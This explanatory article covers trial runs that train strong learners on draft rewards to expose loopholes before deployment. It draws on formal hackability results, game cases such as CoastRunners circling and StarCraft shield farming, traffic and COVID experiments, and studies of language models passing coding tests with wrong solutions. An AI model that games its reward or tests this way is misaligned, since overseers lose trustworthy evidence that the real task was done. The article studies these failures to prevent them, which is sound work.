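# Training strong reinforcement learners on draft rewards to find loopholes before deployment

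## What a trial run on a draft reward is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated workshop or a folder of source code, and receives a number, called the reward, for what happens there. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward. People write the rule that computes the reward, usually as a stand-in for a goal that is harder to put into code, such as winning a race or repairing a bug. Whether collecting more reward also advances the real goal depends on how well the rule matches that goal.

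In a trial run, designers train a capable learner on a draft reward and study whatever scores highest, before anything depends on that reward. The draft reward, which many papers call the proxy, is meant to capture the designers' intended objective. A loophole is a way to score highly on the draft without achieving that objective, and a learner's use of one is called reward hacking or specification gaming. A DeepMind blog post attributes specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. Training can therefore test the reward, because a learner that exploits the draft is working as it should.

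### How a learner raises its score

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for placing the mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. At each step the robot is in some state $s$ (where its arm is, where the mug is) and takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number for that step. A policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps each state to a probability for each possible action. A rollout is one recorded episode of the robot following the policy.

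The rewards in a rollout $\tau$ add up to its return, $G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. Chance affects both the policy's actions and the environment's responses, so one policy produces many different returns. A policy's score is therefore its expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$. Nobody can observe $J$ directly, but the average return over a sample of rollouts is an unbiased estimate of it, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Some drafts are logical formulas instead of sums of points. A temporal-logic objective, for example, formally specifies how a whole rollout must unfold over time, such as requiring that the robot eventually reaches the charger and never enters the stairwell.

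The learner is the algorithm that raises $J$. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the methods that adjust a policy directly (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of rollouts. For each action, it estimates whether the rewards that followed were better or worse than usual from that state. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. It repeats this with fresh batches, and a run may take millions of steps.

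Nothing in that loop refers to the intended objective. Suppose the designers want a tidy house and reward the robot for reducing visible clutter. Dharna and colleagues note that the robot could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. If a few early rollouts include shoving a mug under a table, and those rollouts earn more, PPO will make the robot do it more often. Whether early rollouts include this depends partly on the seed, the random starting point of the run, so two runs that differ only in seed can end in different behaviours.

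### The steps of the practice

People who design rewards already do a loose version of this. Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind published self-driving research how they had designed their rewards, and all eight that answered described trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them also described trial and error. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how designers specify a reward, train an agent on it, observe the agent's behavior and edit the reward by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes methods in which a language model proposes and revises the reward.

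Most of this effort goes into getting the learner to succeed. A trial run, as the term is used here, applies the same methods to try to make the reward fail, so the designers look at different things.

1. Write the draft reward. Separately, choose a held-out measure: some other gauge of success, such as a benchmark score or people's ratings, on which the learner never trains.
2. Train the strongest affordable learner on the draft, with several seeds if the budget allows. A weak learner may never reach the behaviour that a stronger one would exploit later.
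3. Rank the rollouts by draft reward.
4. Watch the ones at the top. Odd behaviour near the bottom of the ranking usually shows only that the learner has not learned much yet.
5. Compare the ranking with the held-out measure. Rollouts that score high on the draft and low on the measure are the suspects.
6. Decide whether the draft stands. If it changes, train again, because a repair can open a new loophole.

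The fifth step needs care, since a rollout can earn a high return despite its undesirable behaviour rather than because of it. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the rollout as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then comparing the two returns. If the original earns more, the draft probably has a loophole. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate a different comparison. They show people pairs of rollouts, one from the policy trained on the draft and one from a reference policy, ask which is better, and use the answers to learn a correction to the draft.

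In the sixth step, designers may patch the draft until it suits only the learner they are testing. Booth and colleagues had 30 experts design rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat, and 68% of them ended up with a reward fitted to their particular algorithm or its settings. These rewards did worse when the learner changed, which is a reason to try the final version of a draft on a different learner. Knox and colleagues would let designers use observed behaviour to correct their account of what counts as a good outcome, but not to shift the task towards whatever the learner finds easy.

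### Why there is nearly always something to find

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions, the draft with expected return $J_1$ and the intended one with expected return $J_2$, and fix an environment and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

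$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy raises the draft reward and lowers the intended one. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. Suppose the draft rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2, so this pair of draft and true rewards is hackable. Now suppose the draft gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen. This draft is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because any switch that raises the draft reward gains at least one rewarded room, which is worth as much as the kitchen it might lose.

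The draft reward is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns 0.9 a day on the draft reward and delivers 1.9 in true value. If it instead cleans the attic every day and never cleans the kitchen, the draft reward rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions by chance), a pair of rewards can be unhackable in only two cases. Either one of the rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same score, or the two are equivalent, ranking all policies in the same order. The reason is geometric. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for how often policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum,

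$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Among the points that policies can reach, every non-trivial reward function has one direction in which it increases fastest. If this direction differs between two rewards, some small step increases one reward and decreases the other. Stochastic policies allow that step because their probabilities can shift by any small amount.

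The theorem still holds when the set contains only policies within some small margin of the best score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, such as the eight fixed cleaning lists, where a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable partner exists for any reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this exception slightly by requiring that the visit counts of those policies not all lie on one line. The exception is of limited use for PPO, which searches among stochastic policies.

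*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that the same kind of reversal is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies when the comparison is between the dynamics of a simulator and those of reality, rather than between two rewards. Many trial runs take place in simulators, so a high score can come from an error in the simulator even when the reward is sound.

These theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and the definition is strict. A reversal counts however small the loss, and even if no learner would ever arrive at either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". But the result rules out a draft that differs from the intended objective and is still safe under every possible change of policy. A trial run addresses the remaining empirical question of which reversals a learner can reach and how much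 loss they cause.

### What a finding proves and what a clean run proves

If a policy earns a high return under the draft reward but fails at the task, the draft has a loophole, whether the learner found it through skill or a lucky seed. Anyone can replay the rollouts to check the return and the failure. Bad behaviour with a low return doesn't prove there is a loophole, because the learner may have failed to optimise a good reward.

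A clean run shows only that one learner, with one budget and one set of seeds, did not find a loophole that the inspectors recognised. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "rollout method" for training on a reward and examining the result, and gives an example of how it misleads. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, and every rollout looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, which the user likes least. More training in the original environment would not have exposed the error, because A was always available there.

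Whether a trial run exposes a loophole also depends on its length and on chance. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the draft reward and true reward rise together for a while before the true reward collapses, so a run that stops early shows no problem. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on coding tasks with known loopholes and found that repeated runs of the same recipe reached widespread hacking at different times. If a trial run finds no loophole, designers can gather stronger evidence with stronger learners, longer runs and more seeds, but they cannot prove that none exists.

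### Reading the code, or asking a model to look

People can find some mistakes in a draft reward on paper, without the expense of training. Knox and colleagues calculated by hand how published self-driving rewards would score a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. Staying parked is a trivial policy, meaning a fixed behaviour that anyone can score without training. Checks of this kind should come before any trial run.

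But they work only for behaviours the reader thinks of, and experts miss flaws even in tiny environments. In the grid world of Booth and colleagues, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed from the task. They tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas a learner maximises the sum over a whole episode. Spotting a flaw can also require knowledge of the environment. The code for a boat-racing score looks harmless until one knows that the targets along the course reappear after a boat hits them, which let a learner circle for points without finishing. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement-learning run for language-model agents, describes audits of the training environments before launch but concedes that "the real test came during training".

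Prompting a model to hunt for flaws falls between these two methods. The model tries out attacks and someone checks whether they earn the reward, but no model is trained on the draft. This takes few resources and can be very productive. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, describes an agent that attacked the coding environments before training and found many exploits that the team had never seen in training runs. The results depend heavily on which model does the attacking. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models for wrong patches that would still pass the tests of 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% with the same prompt.

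A prompted search also lacks the feedback through which reinforcement learning amplifies exploits. When an exploit turns up in one rollout out of thousands, training makes it more likely in each later batch. Deng and colleagues found that a model that rarely hacked before training could discover an exploit and amplify it quickly, while another that hacked more often at the start could take longer before hacking dominated. The MiMo-V2.6 team repeated their attack-and-repair cycle until the agent could no longer break any environment, but still audited rollouts throughout training because a changing policy might find shortcuts the search had missed.

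## Video games whose score served as the reward

Most video games already have a score that can serve as the reward function. Games also take little computation to simulate and often run faster than real time, so researchers have long trained learners on them. Dharna and colleagues add that game designers spend years tuning their scoring so that it draws human players towards skilful play. But a learner gets only the score, without a person's idea of what the game is about, and four cases show how far the two can differ. Nobody started any of these runs to look for a loophole.

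### CoastRunners

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. One of the games OpenAI used in Universe, its software for measuring and training agents, was CoastRunners, a web game about boat racing. (Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call it an Atari game.) Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course.

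OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, which was reasonable because a boat that follows the route passes the targets on its way. On that basis, the company included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement-learning systems could race. The run was meant to evaluate the learner, but it also accidentally tested whether the score was a suitable reward.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its circle to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still about 20 percent above the human average, and higher than any boat can get by completing the course normally. Because no normal race can reach that score, the agent's lead over human players did not come from better racing.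 The draft reward ranks circling above racing, so a stronger learner would only have circled more precisely.

Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies. An agent could learn by copying people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes or share control with it, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, which would value finishing because finishing usually matters in racing games. Clark and Amodei warned that an agent trained this last way might learn from many racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and apply that lesson in a setting where leaving the road is a disaster. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high reward to strange situations that correspond to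 no sensible goal.

All of these use information from outside the score. Rewarding each target only once would be a narrower fix and would have closed this loophole, but it seems obvious only to someone who already knows about the lagoon.

### How long the episode lasts

Whether circling scores more than finishing depends on how much time the boat has. In a simplified race, finishing earns 10 points once and ends the episode, while circling earns 1 point every 4 steps. For now, the boat must commit to one or the other at the start. With a limit of 30 steps, circling earns only 7 points, so finishing is better. Circling first becomes better at a limit of 44 steps, when it earns 11 points, and with 60 steps it earns 15.

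A trial run with a 30-step limit would therefore reveal no problem, but the same reward on a 60-step task would produce a boat that never finishes. A trial run must use episodes as long as the real task's, even though shorter ones take less compute. A larger reward for finishing does not remove the problem, because the loop's total reward exceeds any fixed amount once the episode is long enough. With a finishing reward of 20, the loop would start to earn more than finishing at 84 steps instead of 44.

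Discounting later rewards can hide a loop in the same way as a short time limit. Suppose the race takes 10 steps and has no time limit, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. With $\gamma=0.95$, finishing and looping are worth

$$10\times 0.95^{10}\approx 6.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.95^4}{1-0.95^4}\approx 4.4,$$

so the boat finishes. With $\gamma=0.99$ the values are about 9.0 and 24.4, and the boat circles. A trial run should use the same discount as the run it stands in for.

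If the boat can switch plans, it can outscore either plan alone by circling until it has just enough time left to finish. In the 30-step version, where the race takes 10 steps and the targets are on the way, this earns 5 points from the loop and 10 from the finish. Someone who checked only whether the boat finished would miss the circling, but the late finishing time would reveal it.

### StarCraft units and regenerating shields

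The same thing happened with a reward that researchers wrote themselves. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark for teams of learners, made up of 22 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only its own surroundings, while the game's built-in AI controls the other side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. Because a win or loss at the end gives a learner little information, the default reward also gives points for damage during the battle.

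Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lighter imitation of the benchmark, set out the terms. At each step the whole team receives the health points and shield points that its enemies have just lost. It gets 10 more for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. The environment then rescales everything so that the total should come to at most 20:

$$\text{return}=20\times\frac{\text{damage}+10\times\text{kills}+200\times\text{win}}{\text{all enemy health and shields}+10\times\text{enemies}+200}.$$

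The loophole involves the Protoss, one of the game's races, whose units have shields on top of their health. The shields grow back if the unit isn't hit for a while. Samvelyan reported in a firsthand account for Dharna and colleagues that the policies repeatedly passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and damaged them again.

The reason lies in the reward terms. In a hypothetical battle against a single enemy with 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it earns 150 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, or 360 before rescaling. Stripping its shields and backing off until they recharge earns 50 a round. Eight rounds earn 400, more than the 360 for killing it outright, even though the benchmark counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat. A team that repeatedly strips the shields and then kills the enemy at the end collects both rewards.

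Michalski and colleagues note that regeneration can push the total reward above its supposed maximum of 20, so a return of 25 in the training logs is a reason to watch the rollouts. The win rate is also useful, but only when read alongside the return. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, both Protoss units, the best algorithm in Samvelyan and colleagues' 2019 paper had a median win rate of 31% after 10 million steps. They suspected that the long episodes made learning harder, but agents that repeatedly damaged shields as they regenerated could also have a low win rate. If the return were low too, it would suggest that the agents fight badly, while a high return would suggest that they are exploiting the shields.

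Dharna and colleagues write that the team patched the exploit, but public records suggest that the patch did not fix the problem for all users of the benchmark. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / oxwhirl/smac issues and pull requests*, a list of user reports on the benchmark's code, one user reports a bug in the reward function and another proposes a change titled "Prevent positive reward for allowing enemies to heal". Both are still listed as open, and in 2023 Michalski and colleagues still described returns above 20.

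Rewarding only wins, an option that the benchmark also offers, can also leave loopholes. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, described early experiments of this kind to Dharna and colleagues. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had run out of the area in which the learners control the units. The game's own AI then took over the team and fought well. The win rate could not serve as a held-out measure because it was the reward, so the researchers had to watch the battles to discover the problem. They then changed how the environment handled its boundary.

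### NetHack agents that stayed near the entrance

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a character must go down through more than 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a learner rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly use the game score as the reward instead. The score rises when the character kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels.

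*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that drew 631 submissions. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions (wins), then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking. The organisers knew the score was an imperfect stand-in. They argued that a high score generally goes with good play, since human runs that end in ascension average 6.98 million points. But a player can ascend with 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with as low a score as possible.

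Afterwards the organisers analysed the finalists' recorded games, up to 12,288 for each team. Some entries appeared to stay on the first level. Dharna and colleagues describe this strategy as camping, in which the agents killed monsters near the top of the dungeon without making progress towards the amulet.

Ranking entries by their median score added to the incentive to camp, which meant staying on the first level to survive longer. The competition rotated the starting character, and weak characters such as the Tourist or the Healer die quickly in dangerous places. Keeping a Tourist alive for longer on the first level could raise the median. About one in 20 of the winning entry's games as a Valkyrie, a strong character, scored over 30,000, but each of those games counted no more towards the entry's median of 5,300 than a game that scored 6,000. A character that doesn't explore runs out of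 food, and Hambro and colleagues think that camping contributed to the many deaths from fainting with hunger. Some entries also ended games early once they had reached a certain score, to save evaluation time.

Dharna and colleagues' claim that the agents learned to camp is less certain. Hambro and colleagues say the restriction to the top levels was intentional and attribute the score-chasing to the teams. Hand-written programs with no learning took the top three places overall. The best neural entry, RAPH, was one of those that seemed to stay on the first level, and it used a trained network only for fighting. Hand-written rules controlled where it went, so in that entry at least, the camping came from the programmers. The contest is therefore weaker evidence than CoastRunners about what a learner will discover. It is still good evidence of a loophole in the score, which exists whether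 a person or a program finds it.

Hambro and colleagues proposed that future contests rank entries by the achievements they reach in the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the change in score at each step, but also reports a separate measure of progress derived from games that people played.

Checking directly for an achievement can also go wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a later experiment by Martin Klissarov and colleagues, in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent passed the success check in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods, but recordings showed that it had never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance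 at random at each step, so eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the check counted this as success. Earlier learners had trained on the same task without finding this loophole. Klissarov's team suspected that their agent found it because an additional reward, based on a language model's judgments of progress in the game, led it to explore more widely.

### A Pokémon player that watched the water

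In Pokémon Red, a role-playing game, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns anything as substantial as a badge. Peter Whidden, who trained agents on the game, wanted an earlier signal that would encourage exploration. As Whidden told Dharna and colleagues, the first version paid for novelty. The program kept a collection $M$ of shrunken screen images. At each step it compared the current image $x_t$ with the collection and paid

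$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \min_{m\in M}\lVert x_t-m\rVert>\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold for how different an image must be to count as new. It then added each new image to the collection.

This worked at first. The agent quickly left the room where the game starts and went outdoors, but then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden studied the spot and found that the agent stayed because of the animated water, animated flowers and people walking about. Each of these changes only a little, but they change independently, so together they produce many different screens. If six things on a screen can each be in four positions, the screen can show $4^6=4{,}096$ different pictures while the agent stands still. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that seeks novelty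 and gets stuck in front of a screen of static.

Whidden raised the threshold so that small animations no longer counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. This worked because two frames of moving water differ less than two places do. If the threshold were too high, two similar stretches of forest would count as one place. Dharna and colleagues also consider letting the agent observe what is on the screen, such as "flowers", instead of raw pixels. They warn that the agent might then find a new source of novelty at that level.

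Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a planned trial run. The reward was an early draft that nothing yet depended on, and Whidden looked at what the agent did before changing the reward. The experiments were also quick to repeat. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each session covered two hours of game time, took about six minutes and ran alongside 39 others. But Whidden was trying to get an agent to play the game, and noticed the loophole because the agent got stuck. Later work on the game was more systematic. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, trained an agent that completes the game's opening as far as Cerulean City. They also compared versions of their set-up and found agents exploiting particular reward signals.

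### The reward together with the map

In all four games the loophole depended on both the reward and the environment, so nobody could have found it by reading the reward alone. StarCraft shows this most clearly because the same formula covers all 22 battles. In seven of them, marines fight marines, which do not regain health on their own, so there is nothing to farm. In eight, the enemy army includes Zealots, whose shields grow back, and the formula rewards the agent for letting them live. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. Whidden's novelty reward would have caused no such trouble in a game with still scenery.

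Knowing the environment isn't always enough to spot a loophole either. Samvelyan and colleagues describe both the regenerating shields and the reward for damage in the same paper, but it was the learners that found the loophole the two create together.

The cases suggest one more trivial policy to score before training. Targets, shields, monsters and unfamiliar screens all came back after the agent had collected them, so it could keep collecting without getting closer to the goal. A designer can find the terms in a draft that reward something renewable and script a policy that stays beside it for a whole episode. If that policy outscores a competent attempt at the task, the draft needs work. The results of this check, like those of a trial run, depend on the map as much as on the reward. A team that had tested the StarCraft reward only on battles between marines would have found no shield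 farming, but would have encountered it as soon as the enemy was Protoss.

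## Nine flawed rewards tested with weaker and stronger learners

Klissarov's NetHack agent found a loophole that earlier learners had missed, but it also trained on an extra reward, so the case can't show how much a learner's strength matters. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the effect of strength directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine deliberately flawed draft rewards, trained weaker and stronger learners on them, and scored the policies on an intended reward that the learners never saw. Their result is the main experimental support for using a strong learner in a trial run.

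### Four environments and nine drafts

In the traffic environment, a policy controls a few autonomous cars among many simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it sets the level of social-distancing rules for a simulated population and receives test results but not true infection numbers. In the glucose environment, it chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies up a river and shoots at enemies.

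Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. A misweighted reward has the right terms but gives one of them the wrong weight. A reward with an ontological flaw uses a different quantity to measure the same idea, such as speed in place of commute time. A reward with a scope flaw measures the right thing over too small an area or period.

| Environment | Intended objective | Flaw in the draft | Kind | Did larger networks lower the intended reward? | Was the drop sharp? |
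|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, smooth driving | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
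| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the intended reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. The intended reward fell in one of the four misweighting cases and three of the four ontological cases. These are too few cases to rank the kinds of flaw, and the categories overlap, since ignoring political costs is the same as giving them a weight of zero. The five-in-nine rate is also not an estimate of how often ordinary draft rewards go wrong, because Pan and colleagues chose these nine to study the problem.

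A draft reward marked "no" in the table can still have a loophole. In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the game score rose along with the draft reward. But some agents also found a loophole, a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

### The highway merge

The clearest case is the traffic draft in which speed replaces commute time. The policy sets the acceleration of autonomous cars waiting on a ramp beside a highway full of simulated human drivers. In the version used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the draft combines speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and the intended reward has commute time in place of speed.

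Small networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because highway cars greatly outnumber cars on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

Some made-up numbers show why this pays. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the highway cars travel at 18 metres per second and the merging car at 12, for an average of 17.7. If it stops, the others travel at 20 and the average is 19.0. In general, with $n$ highway cars that each gain $\Delta v$ when the ramp car stops, and a ramp car that gives up speed $v_r$, stopping raises the average speed whenever

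$$n\,\Delta v > v_r.$$

Here the inequality is $38 > 12$. With only five highway cars, it would be $10 < 12$, and merging would score higher. As in the games, the loophole depends on the environment as well as the reward.

Commute times show the opposite. Over 600 metres, the average is about 34 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, the highway cars need only 30 seconds each, but after five minutes the waiting car has raised the average to 43.5 seconds, and the average keeps rising for as long as it waits.

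Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later measured the drop in intended reward in the traffic environment with five seeds. A policy that imitates ordinary human driving had an intended reward of −2.28 thousand, and one trained on the intended reward reached −0.93 thousand. Training on average speed gave a median of −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad as the human-like policy. The standard deviation across seeds was only 3.53 thousand, so the result did not depend on one unlucky run.

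It is odd that the small networks did not learn this exploit, because stopping is simpler than merging, and even a tiny network can learn to brake all the time. They probably could represent the exploit but converged on merging during training. A designer could also have exposed the flaw without a large network, by scripting a car that parks on the ramp before training anything, much like the parked car that Knox and colleagues scored by hand.

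The COVID exploit would have been harder to guess. When the draft reward omitted political costs, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy counts as a failure because the intended reward includes the political cost of imposing rules before the public can see a reason for them, though many health officials would prefer it.

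The glucose case depends even more on which objective the researchers called the intended one. Pan and colleagues trained on health risk and treated cost as the true goal. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but gave more insulin, so treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two, using a draft reward that emphasised the cost of insulin and an intended reward that measured health. Training on that draft lowered the intended reward from −72.6 thousand, for their starting policy, to −599.0 thousand. Their version is easier to recognise as a failure, but in both versions optimising the draft reward worsened the intended one.

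### Four meanings of capability

Pan and colleagues treated capability as the range of policies a learner can effectively search. For all nine draft rewards, they varied the network's parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude. They then varied three other factors, each in one environment, to check whether the pattern held.

- **Action resolution:** in traffic, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the draft reward roughly constant and lowered the intended reward.
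- **Observation noise:** in the COVID environment, they changed how much of the population took random tests. More testing gave the policy a clearer view of the epidemic. The draft reward barely changed and the intended reward fell slightly.
- **Training time:** in Riverraid, they trained for longer on the draft that gave smoothness too little weight. The two rewards rose together at first, and then the intended reward fell.

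Finer actions enlarge the set of policies available to the learner, more testing gives it better information, and longer training only continues the same search. A larger network can represent more policies, but it also changes how training proceeds and does not always produce a better agent.

The paper is usually summarized as showing that stronger learners get more draft reward and less intended reward. In the action and observation sweeps, intended reward fell but draft reward barely changed. Someone tracking only draft reward would have seen almost no sign of the problem, which is a good reason to have a held-out measure.

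Larger networks did not lower the intended reward under the Riverraid smoothness draft, but longer training did. A trial with a large network and a short training run could therefore have missed the flaw. Draft rewards should be tested with learners that are strong in training time, controls and sensors as well as network size.

### Why weak learners can mislead

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a material at a threshold, as when water freezes. Pan and colleagues use the term for a capability threshold at which a policy's behaviour changes qualitatively and the intended reward drops sharply. In the highway merge task, the threshold lies between the networks that merge and the larger ones that stop.

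This undermines a natural way to save money, which is to train several small networks, plot the intended reward against size and extend the line to the network the designer plans to use. If all the small networks are below the threshold, every rollout shows cars merging, so a line through those results can't predict stopping. Sharp changes can also go the other way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where a system picks the highest-scoring of several sampled answers and, as the number of samples grows, the true reward falls or stays flat and then suddenly rises.

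How bad this is depends on why the change looks sudden. Weak learners may be unable to find the exploit, in which case more weak runs won't help, or they may find it only rarely. A car either merges or stops, so a single run per network size will show a jump even if the chance of learning to stop rises smoothly. Suppose a small network learns the exploit in 5% of seeds. Five runs would find it about 23% of the time, and a designer would need 45 runs for a 90% chance. Small networks take little enough compute that 45 runs may be practical. For a behaviour as simple as braking on a ramp, I expect the second explanation is at least partly right, but the sharp drops alone are not enough to tell.

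### Spotting a bad policy without the intended reward

In many real tasks, designers can measure the intended reward only occasionally or not at all. Pan and colleagues therefore set up an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether another policy is also acceptable. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, and the policies it judged came from the traffic and COVID experiments. One researcher labelled the policies by their intended reward and left out ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

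The baseline detectors measure how differently the two policies act. At each step of a rollout, they compute the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, using either Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance. They then take the average or the range of these distances over the rollout, and a large value suggests a problem.

The main score was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%. The detector that averaged Jensen–Shannon divergence scored about 89% on one traffic draft but 45% on the COVID draft that ignored political costs. The detector that used the range of Hellinger distances scored about 88% on that COVID draft but 57% on the traffic draft that measured speed only near the merge. Every baseline detector fell below 60% on at least one draft, and a designer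 would not know in advance which one to trust.

These distances can be large because a policy is better than the trusted one. They can also be small for a policy that ends up somewhere very different, because small differences in its actions add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in the glucose environment, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. Comparing the situations that policies reach would catch this, but comparing their actions step by step may not. In a trial run, the detectors are most useful for deciding which rollouts a person should watch first.

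Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found an earlier warning sign in language models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They regularly questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions that passed the tests but failed the real task, to see whether it could tell that the solutions were wrong, that the tests would accept them, and why. Among checkpoints where under 5% of the model's own solutions were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those that had done poorly on these questions and 37% for those that had done well. The method needs examples of the exploit, so it can't be used to detect one that nobody has thought of.

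### Later results on size

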